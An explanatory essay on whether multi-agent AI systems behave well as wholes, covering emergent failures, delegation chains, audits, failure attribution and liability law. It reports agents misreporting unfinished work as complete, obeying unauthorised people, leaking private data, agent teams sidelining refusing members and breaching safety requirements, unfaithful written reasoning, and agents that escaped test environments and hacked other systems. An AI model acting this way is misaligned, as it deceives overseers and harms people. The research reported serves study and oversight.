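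One person can run a thousand agents, so the limit on identifiers would have to apply to the principal, with every agent's identifier derived from the principal's single certificate. That would stop one person's twenty agents from posing as twenty independent witnesses. Pseudonyms protect privacy less in a small arena. If only three doctors work in the district, a pseudonym with the role "doctor" hides very little. The limit is also harder to enforce on organisations than on people, because a company can easily set up subsidiaries that could each get their own certificate.

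### Who should vouch for an agent

FIRE's designers assumed that participants in an open system would not rely on a central reputation service, since they have no reason to trust whoever runs it. Douceur showed that without a central authority, no one can tell how many participants there are. The two positions are compatible if a central body only ensures that each principal has one identity and leaves participants to judge reliability for themselves. The remaining disagreement is about who should vouch for the ability and intentions of a stranger with no record.

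The view that designers should specify norms implies that whoever vouches for a participant should be an organisation that takes on a commitment. For example, an aid agency that introduces the volunteer group might promise to redo the survey if the results turn out to be false. Anyone can check the record to see whether the agency keeps such promises, but residents who belong to no organisation have nobody to introduce them.

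Economists would let people vouch for others if they stand to lose money by being wrong. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings designed a scheme in which brokers buy reports about participants and sell the results. Payments are set so that anyone who reports falsely gradually loses money. The scheme handles reports of "cooperated" or "cheated" but may not work for finer ratings. Deposits, like entry fees, have the drawback that a wealthy fraud can afford them more easily than an honest volunteer can.

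Supporters of human command would have a person or public body that can lose an office or licence over a bad decision choose which agents to admit, at least where an agent could do irreversible harm. Lee and See note that people already trust unfamiliar engineers in this way, because of the training and regulation behind the profession. Human review is slow when hundreds of agents arrive in an afternoon, and it adds little protection if the official admits them all by habit, as users of coding agents approve most requests.

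Researchers could compare the three arrangements in a simulated rescue with the same participants each time. One group would return under a new name after being expelled, another would bring twenty invented witnesses, and an honest owner would replace its agent's model halfway through. The researchers should count both the harmful participants each arrangement admits and the hours honest newcomers wait for useful work, because a rule could keep out every harmful participant by turning everyone away.

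## Do well-behaved participants make a well-behaved system?

Suppose the coordinator's admission rules work perfectly, so that every agent in the rescue is honest, capable and careful. Some designers would expect the operation to run well, while others would still expect failures that testing each agent on its own could not have revealed.

It is reasonable to expect well-behaved participants to make a well-behaved system. Engineers build reliable machines from parts they have tested separately, and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could combine thousands of small proofs because each was correct by itself. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, thought it natural to expect little trouble between simple programs that follow rules. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual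 agents*, note that one might expect agents trained to behave ethically to reinforce each other.

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that the local rules by which agents influence each other can cause harm to a whole population. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, adds that testing each agent in isolation may miss such failures. For example, 50 agents might each send evacuees down the fastest road and together block it.

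The answer depends largely on whether the property in question is affected by what other agents do. Their actions don't change whether a lemma is correct, but a road stays fast only while most people use another one.

### Feedback between agents

Feedback occurs when agents react to signals that their own reactions help to produce. The Flash Crash of May 2010 is a well-documented case. A fund company's program had to sell 75,000 futures contracts, and it aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume often means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast trading programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, and every resale counted as volume.

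To see the danger in a simplified case, suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. Each minute's volume is then 10,000 contracts plus 0.09*k* times the previous minute's volume.

| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Total volume per minute | Fund's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settles at 10,989 | 989 |
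| 5 | Settles at 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | Settles at 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows by more than 8% every minute | Grow without limit |

The fund's program follows the same rule in every row. Testing it in a calm market would show modest, steady sales, and testing one fast trader would show only that it resells what it buys.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes and finished after about 20. The regulators said an earlier sale of the same size took more than five hours. In one 14-second period, fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The disruption spread to ordinary shares. TraderPlanet (2010) reprints the official count of more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices far from those of moments before.

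*SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the lessons of the official report, which concluded that automated selling and other trading programs can together drain a market of buyers very quickly. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation by an economist at one of the regulators and his co-authors, reports that the fast traders behaved on May 6 as they had on the previous three days. Their earlier behavior therefore gave no warning of the crash.

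But the crash is an imperfect example of well-behaved participants producing a bad result. A program that ignores price is arguably badly designed, and a tougher test of that program alone might have exposed the flaw. The same futures market also had at least one dishonest participant, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating it with orders he meant to cancel. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash.

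### The bots that seemed to fight

Wikipedia's bots, programs that make routine edits to its articles, looked like a better test. They follow the same rules and share the goal of improving the encyclopedia, as one of the researchers points out in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. Over the decade, bots on English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times each, compared with three times for people undoing other people's edits. The University of Oxford reported that the first reversal between two bots came an average of about a month after the edit, and that further reversals often continued for years.

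Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, looked at what the bots were doing and found that most of these reversals were routine maintenance. They illustrate the mistake with a later case, from March 2013, in which a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Those bots had spent years adding links between different language versions of each article. A central database had since made the links redundant, and Addbot was removing them with the community's approval. By the earlier measure, this cleanup would be an enormous fight.

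Real conflicts between bots do occur. For example, two bots might both remove images that lack a proper copyright statement but disagree about what counts as proper. Geiger and Halfaker couldn't tell such a dispute from a clean-up by counting edits, so they also read the edit summaries and the discussions behind them.

This result removes most of the evidence that good bots fight, but it doesn't show that good bots are enough to make a well-behaved system. Wikipedia also has a group that approves each bot's task in advance, and administrators who can block a bot that malfunctions. These arrangements may have limited conflict between the bots.

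### Random bots that helped people

A participant that looks worse on its own can also improve the whole system. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, put 4,000 people into 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each person had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' and could see only those neighbours. The researchers added three bots to some of the networks.

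Careful players can get stuck in this game. Four people in a row, with two colours available, might choose red, blue, blue, red, so that the two in the middle clash. The second person gains nothing by switching to red, because she would stop clashing with the third person but start clashing with the first, so she stays put. If she switched anyway, the first person could change to blue, and no clashes would remain.

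In a colour-choosing game, Shirado and Christakis found that centrally placed bots cut the median solution time by 55.6 per cent when they occasionally picked a colour at random. The bots also changed how people played with each other, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' immediate neighbours.

A test of each bot alone would probably have favoured the one that never made a pointless move. But the experiment used very simple bots, and everyone wanted the same result. In a commentary, Gächter suggests testing how the bots' best position and amount of randomness change with people's incentives. Random moves would be harder to justify if the bots were directing ambulances rather than choosing colours.

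### Errors that agents share

Suppose three agents built on the same model inspect each building, and each misses 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 1 in 1,000 unsafe buildings. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a type of damage that the model never recognises, all three miss just over 8 per cent of unsafe buildings. Each agent scores 90 per cent on its own test in both cases, so the coordinator can't tell from the scores which system she has.

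*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers tried to find weaknesses in a group of agents. In one case, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to judge whether a warning about their owner's account was genuine. They correctly rejected it, but both had checked it by asking for confirmation through the account in doubt. One of them then praised their agreement as "good redundancy". The case shows how agreement can create false confidence, but it doesn't tell us how often this happens.

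Agents can also develop a shared bias by interacting. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and had them try to choose the same name for something. Whole populations settled on one name. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites this research as evidence that a group can become biased even when its members show no bias individually.

### Intent that weakens along a chain

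When agents delegate to other agents, each step can lose part of what the first person wanted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the total loss after *k* steps as 1 - (1 - *ε*)*ᵏ*, where *ε* is the share of the remaining intent lost at each step. If each step loses 3 per cent, any single agent would test as 97 per cent faithful, but five steps would lose about 14 per cent of the original intent and ten steps about 26 per cent.

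The formula treats intent as a quantity that shrinks evenly, but a requirement can also remain in the text but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A reviewer notes that a document must not go out because security approval is missing. The next note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The agent that reads this note acknowledges the missing approval and asks to send the document anyway.

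Sun and colleagues compared several ways of rewriting such requirements. When the original requirement was passed on unchanged, no agent chose a forbidden action. After repeated compression, 97.2 per cent of the notes no longer gave the requirement as a reason to stop, and agents chose a forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of cases. When the notes left the matter for someone else to deal with, agents chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent of cases. The researchers chose kinds of rewriting likely to weaken a requirement, and the last agent couldn't consult the original policy, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they normally do.

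Better models may not fix this. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that left each other notes about unfamiliar worlds. The loss from these handovers was greatest in worlds at the edge of a model's ability, so a stronger model had the same trouble in different worlds. Most of the loss came from repeated summarising, and telling the agents what to include in their notes didn't help.

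Giving every agent the original requirement is a more promising remedy. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, restoring the full requirement to the damaged notes reduced forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, go further by pairing each requirement with a condition that ordinary code can check. With one small model, code caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model given the same information caught 59 per cent. However, the code can check only the requirements that the first agent extracted correctly.

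### The same model alone and in a team

The most direct evidence on the dispute comes from Shen and colleagues, who gave a single agent and a team of agents the same jobs, using ten business proposals and two software projects. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than a single agent, but followed the model's published ethical guidelines less closely. Single agents refused more often, which explained about a fifth of the difference. When some members of a team declined to take part, the others stopped writing to them and carried on working.

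Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars a patient. Catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least 1,445 dollars a patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the budget.

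A team of one manager and eight programmers running on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An organisation could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone, or even by testing a team on the other task.

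In the sepsis task, agents in a team were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a danger they noticed. Each agent wrote only its own part, and none was responsible for the safety of the whole program. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than the team. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviors explained much less of the gap in the news task.

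Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, mutual review and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole project and give one agent the duty and authority to enforce them in anyone's work.

This is strong evidence that agents that behave well on their own don't necessarily behave well in a team. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, and tested only Claude models. They also took the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might defend a different balance between cost and missed cases. And in the rescue, no manager could give one agent authority over the work of twenty organisations.

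### How much of Moltbook was agents?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity. This seemed to show what large numbers of agents do without human direction.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this people had directed. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li therefore measured how much the gaps between an agent's posts varied, dividing their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, which suggests a timer, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give 1.44, which suggests that a person stepped in.

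Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1. None of the six most famous episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. A security lapse had also revealed that about 17,000 people were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

Timing is an imperfect guide to whether a person is involved in an agent's posts. Shapira and colleagues used the same software and found that scheduled tasks often failed to run, so an agent might post irregularly because of a fault. A person can also write an agent's posts and let the timer publish them. Li's best check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits with people being closely involved with those agents, though the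 content of the posts showed no link with their timing.

Studies of the site as a whole disagree about how social it was. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human communities in the site's first eight months, while *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether the agents were interacting or only appearing to. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that hostile early posts led to more hostile replies in the same thread. But the agents usually dropped a quarrel instead of escalating it, so this feedback tended to die out.

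People also started most of the agents' actions in *Agents of Chaos*. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, started processes that never ended and reported unfinished work as complete. Most of these failures involved a single agent, so they don't show that good agents form bad systems. A few required more than one agent, such as when one passed an unsafe practice to another. Contact between agents also helped when one warned another about a suspicious request and the two agreed to be more careful. The trial had no comparison group of isolated agents, so it can't show whether contact did more harm than good.

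### Do the safeguards work?

*Circuit breakers* stop activity when it moves too fast. In the Flash Crash, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. A brief pause can evidently interrupt feedback. But a circuit breaker on only one part of a system may shift the problem to other parts. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early view that the New York Stock Exchange made matters worse by slowing its trading when other exchanges did not. Later rules applied to all exchanges, but on 24 August 2015 they halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

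*Rate limits* cap how much any participant can do in a given time. In the worked example, a ceiling on the fund's sales per minute would have stopped the loop at any value of *k*. Moltbook began without them, and four accounts produced 32.1 per cent of its comments. Their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the site intervened. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that hard limits there changed behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored advice. A limit on each account does little if one person can open hundreds of accounts. Slowing agents down can also hide a problem, since bots that undo each other's work once a month may continue for years before anyone notices.

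Using different models should reduce shared errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The coordinator might get more variety by giving one agent drone images and another residents' reports.

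*Staged admission* lets a participant do a small amount of work before it does more. Wikipedia's approval group considers each task separately, so Addbot's owner had to apply even for the bot's 32nd task. The group took two days, which would be slow for a rescue. A small trial is good at exposing a faulty agent, but it can miss problems that appear only at full scale. One agent that sends evacuees down the fastest road will pass its trial, because the other 49 agents aren't yet sending people down the same road.

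### A test of the whole system

To settle the dispute for a given kind of system, researchers could first test each agent as its owner normally would, and have forecasters use the scores to predict how often the whole system will fail. They would then run the system in a simulated rescue, with no attackers at first, and vary the length of the delegation chains, the mix of models and the number of urgent calls. Individual tests are good enough if the forecasts are accurate in conditions the forecasters haven't seen, but not if failures rise sharply while the individual scores stay the same.

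In some runs, the researchers should replace the live agents around each participant with recordings of those agents from an earlier run. The participant would see the same kinds of messages, but nobody would react to what the participant does. Failures that disappear in these runs must depend on feedback. The researchers should also switch each safeguard on and off at random, and count both the harm and the useful work it prevents.

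Testing small groups may be a workable compromise between testing one agent and testing the whole system. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studied agents that sorted security alerts while a stubborn minority argued for one answer. Groups reached very different decisions on alerts that a lone agent judged almost identically, so individual tests were a poor guide to group behaviour. But a model fitted to group behaviour correctly predicted how populations of 24 and 48 agents would respond.

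Rare failures are harder to find. If a system fails once in 1,000 rescues, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. They can't ask real responders to take part in 3,000 rescues, so most runs would have to use simulated people. Researchers could then do a smaller number of runs with real responders to check whether the simulated ones refuse tasks, get tired and misread messages in the same ways.

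## Who answers for a joint outcome, and can the record show it?

A system can fail even when every participant has passed its own tests, and the people it harms will want to know who answers for the failure. Suppose a volunteer group's drone sends a photograph of a damaged school without marking it as a day old. An aid agency's software agent estimates from the photograph that the roof is about to collapse. The coordinator sends her only crew, which finds that engineers had propped up the roof overnight. Meanwhile, a woman trapped two streets away waits an extra 40 minutes for help and loses a leg.

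Asking who is responsible for this can mean three things:

- *What caused the outcome?* The old photograph, the agent's failure to check its date and the coordinator's decision all did, since a change to any of them would probably have brought help sooner.
- *Who had a duty to prevent it?* If the aid agency had promised to reject photographs more than an hour old, it failed in its duty. The volunteers may have broken no rule at all.
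- *Who must repair it?* The maker of the agent or an insurer may have to pay the woman, even if neither was careless.

Records help most with the first question. Duties come from rules and promises, and the obligation to pay comes from law or contract.

### A common format for provenance

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard format for recording where something came from. One of its editors, Luc Moreau, also helped propose human-agent collectives.

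The model has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a photograph or a report. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, in PROV's wider sense, is any person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened; "party" is less confusing here. Seven relations connect them:

| Relation | What it connects | In the rescue |
|---|---|---|
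| Generation | An entity and the activity that produced it | Monday's survey flight produced photograph 31 |
| Usage | An activity and an entity it used | Tuesday's 10:05 assessment used photograph 31 |
| Derivation | An entity and an earlier one it came from | The damage estimate came from photograph 31 |
| Communication | Two activities, one using what the other produced | The 10:12 dispatch decision used the assessment's estimate |
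| Attribution | An entity and a party | The estimate is the damage agent's |
| Association | An activity and a party, with any plan it followed | The coordinator made the dispatch decision under the emergency service's guidelines |
| Delegation | A party and the party it acted for | The damage agent acted for the aid agency |

An investigator can follow these links from the dispatch decision back to Monday's flight and find within minutes that the photograph was old. The last row also matters because, under PROV's definition, a party that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the result.

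Derivation is the hardest relation to establish. W3C points out that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the first affecting the second, as when a painter mixes a colour and never applies it. The coordinator might have opened the damage estimate but sent the crew because a teacher had phoned her. A log of the files she opened and the orders she sent would look the same whether she acted on the estimate or the call.

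### Why logs of actions leave out reasons

Software can easily log each file it opens, tool it calls and message it sends. But the log won't include reasons, or options the coordinator considered and rejected, unless somebody writes them down.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how well five language models could find where a fault began, given different amounts of recorded information. In each of 216 constructed runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and every later step worked correctly on that record. With the full record of a run, the models identified the right step in 34 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that common monitoring standards provide, they nearly always detected that a run had failed but found the origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid what each component had chosen, no model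 ever found the origin.

That last result is partly a product of the design, because the runs came in pairs that looked identical once the choice was hidden. It shows that a log can be enough to detect a problem but not to find its cause, though it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. In tests where the evidence fitted two origins equally well, two of the five models still named one origin every time, even with instructions meant to prevent unsupported answers.

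Asking agents to write down their reasons helps only to a degree. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An agent's stated reason therefore needs checking. It is safer to save what the agent or person had in front of them at the time, including the options, the stated confidence and the deadline.

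### An audit of one scientist and a team of agents

Full transcripts of what participants told each other come closer to recording reasons. In a November study, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept such transcripts at a beamline, where intense X-rays from a particle accelerator strike a sample. One scientist and a team of agents spent more than 50 active hours over three sessions mapping how tiny particles pack together in thin films.

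The scientist instructed a lead agent, which divided the work among four specialist agents. One operated the instrument, one analysed the images, one chose where to measure next and one plotted the results. All of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Afterwards, an auditing program built on Claude Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It traced who introduced, noticed and fixed each error, and which earlier contributions each decision drew on. A link counted only if two of three model-based checkers accepted it.

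| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,362 | 1,881 | 1,551 |
| Error corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Corrections involving several participants | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Decisions | 467 | 696 | 470 |
| Decisions drawing on another participant's input | 52% | 44% | 49% |

One participant introduced, noticed and fixed the error alone in only 7 to 13 per cent of corrections. In one case, the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05 mm grid, although the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the code wasn't applying it properly, so the error couldn't have been found from a log of settings. The agent that chose the measurements corrected the code.

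The scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text, but made 51 to 55 per cent of the decisions that were made by someone other than the idea's proposer. How much a participant wrote is evidently a poor measure of how much control they had.

These figures describe influence, not duty. A coordinator who adopts an agent's suggestion may still be the only one with a duty to check it.

### What weak agreement between raters means for audits

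Luthra and colleagues also had people and two OpenAI models label samples of the same material. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

The audit's two model raters agreed closely, with kappas of 0.86 or more. The two human annotators agreed much less, both with the audit and with each other. When they judged the purpose of a message, their kappa was 0.47 with each other and 0.44 and 0.48 with the audit, on a sample that deliberately included hard cases. When they judged whether routine messages involved any interpretation, they gave the same answer for 62 per cent of the messages, but chance alone would have produced about 51 per cent, so kappa was (0.62 - 0.51) / (1 - 0.51), or about 0.22.

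High agreement between two copies of a model therefore shows that the audit is consistent, but not that people would reach the same judgement. Part of the gap came from the definition of interpretation. The audit counted a message as interpretation if it contained any, while the people tended to go by its main content. In a sample of ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, the audit labelled 90 per cent as interpretation, while the two people labelled 65 and 49 per cent. Averaging over more messages wouldn't remove a difference in definition.

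The chains of who did what were more reliable. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains, but only 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision chains. When the researchers kept only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, 58 to 70 per cent of corrections still involved several participants, and 37 to 46 per cent of decisions still drew on someone else's input. The totals are therefore reasonably reliable, but an individual decision chain is too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone, at least until a person has read the messages behind it.

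Records were also easy to keep at the beamline because one team ran every agent on one platform. In a rescue involving twenty organisations, each organisation would hold only part of the transcript.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

The beamline audit traced errors that the participants had caught themselves. Finding the cause of a failure that nobody caught is harder. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, for which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated methods in the study that introduced Who&When identified the agent correctly 53.5 per cent of the time and the step 14.2 per cent of the time. Another 2025 method, based on causal inference, reached 36.2 per cent for the step.

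Newer models given a plain prompt beat the original study's results. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the longer logs, which average 29 steps. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right step most often, at 39 per cent. The percentages imply a test set of only 28 logs, so one log changes a score by almost four percentage points.

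More complete records also help investigators find the step that caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures and recorded what each agent was told as well as what it produced. Accuracy in identifying that step was 30 per cent with the complete record and 17 per cent with outputs alone. Letting the investigating agent rerun parts of the work raised accuracy to 33 per cent.

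Much higher figures usually come from errors that researchers planted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a program that found the exact step in 91 per cent of planted failures but only 27 per cent of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. The program still scored 87 per cent on planted failures when the researchers masked the content words, which suggests that planted errors leave traces in the form of the text that natural errors may not.

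Attributing a failure is difficult partly because the question itself is ambiguous. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked 289 logs and disagreed on the faulty step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code first. Chen and colleagues reduce this ambiguity with a rule that assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it. In the rescue, this rule would assign the failure to the damage agent if checking dates was its job and to the coordinator if it was hers, although the events are identical. The apparent finding about cause therefore depends on who had which duty.

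Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence just by reading a transcript. An investigator should restore the system to a saved state, change one thing and run it again. For the school, that would mean giving the damage agent the photograph with its correct date and checking whether the estimate changes.

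The saved state has to be complete. In the researchers' own test, which used no language model, restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The copies all behaved the same way as each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshot had left out the random number generator's position, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 cases matched the original run.

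Reruns have limits that better snapshots won't remove. No snapshot can return the coordinator to their state of mind at 10:12. And if two agents had independently reported a collapsing roof, and either report was enough to send the crew, the crew would still have gone after one report was corrected, so a test that changes one thing at a time would clear both agents.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

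When the cause of a failure is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

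The operators and pilots did make mistakes, so Elish's argument is about how blame is divided. A 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues supports part of it. They described to participants car crashes in which a person and a machine had shared control. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

The argument is weaker when the person had real control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television programme. Investigators also criticised Uber's software and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The legal outcome was lopsided, but the driver could have watched the road. Elish's description fits much better for a coordinator who approves 400 actions an hour and has nine seconds for each.

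To tell these cases apart, a record has to show what the person did and how much control they had, including what they could see, how much time they had, what else was waiting and whether they could refuse. It should also include the decisions of the people who designed and deployed the system. A detailed log of the coordinator's clicks that omits how the aid agency tested its agent will make her look like the only cause. Researchers could test this by giving mock investigators records of the same accident with and without the extra material and comparing whom they blame.

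In work from 2014 onwards, Chopra and Singh treat accountability as a requirement that designers specify like any other, which would settle much of the question before anything goes wrong. For each expectation, the design states who may call whom to account. They distinguish accountability from traceability, which only supports it, and from blame, since a party that gives an account may have a good excuse. In the rescue, a recorded commitment could make the aid agency accountable to the emergency service for checking the age of photographs. The emergency service could be accountable to residents for how it ranks calls. The coordinator would then answer only for choices she had the time and information to make.

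Somebody must also answer for an agent whose principal has left. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, separates the principal's mandate from ownership, meaning the power to keep an agent running or shut it down. The principal is responsible while the mandate lasts, and the owner is responsible once nobody holds a mandate. If the aid agency leaves and a software company keeps the agent running, the company would answer for it. This is a sensible default, but it binds only companies that have accepted it or that the law compels to follow it.

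### The law in December 2026

The injured woman never agreed to any protocol, so her claim depends on the law. European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and covers AI and other software (Covington, 2025). The 1985 directive still governs products that went on the market before that date (Baker McKenzie, 2025), so both regimes will apply for years.

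The woman would still have to show that the damage agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A wrong estimate doesn't prove a defect. But the directive makes her task easier with disclosure duties, which Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes, and with presumptions in favour of claimants that the maker has to rebut. For example, the court presumes a defect if the maker withholds evidence that it has been ordered to disclose. Reed Smith expects these presumptions to increase litigation.

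If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and a mistake by the coordinator doesn't reduce what they owe her. She can therefore receive compensation before anyone works out how much each party contributed.

The directive compensates individuals but not organisations, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include the volunteers' drone program. The log a claimant needs may also no longer exist when she sues. She has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the party responsible, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*, but the AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. For emergency dispatch, even that duty, like the oversight duties in Article 14, won't apply until December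 2027.

Elsewhere, the law has mostly not allowed organisations to avoid responsibility by blaming their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Since January 2026, Californian law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault.

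Regulators can also act without waiting for a victim to sue. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to such testing because of an exemption for research.

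A fine would not compensate the owners of the hacked systems. The Product Liability Directive probably wouldn't either, because a company can't claim under it and a model still in testing may not be on the market. The owners would have to rely on contracts or on ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

### Which gaps need records and which need rules

| Gap | What would close it |
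|---|---|
| Nobody knows which photograph the estimate came from | A provenance record |
| Nobody knows what the coordinator saw or how long she had | A record made at the moment of decision |
| Nobody knows whether the correct date would have changed the estimate | A complete saved state and a rerun |
| Each organisation holds part of the record, or deletes it | A rule on what to keep, for how long and who may see it |
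| Experts disagree about which step was the mistake | A rule, set beforehand, on who checks what |
| The responsible party has left or can't pay | Compulsory insurance or a deposit |
| Everyone did their duty and someone was still hurt | A rule on who pays without fault |

Some of the records also need rules in place first. Full transcripts expose residents' medical details and every hesitation by staff, and an organisation that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write down less. A rescue agreement could allow only investigators to see the records and require each organisation to keep its logs for at least as long as an injured person can sue.

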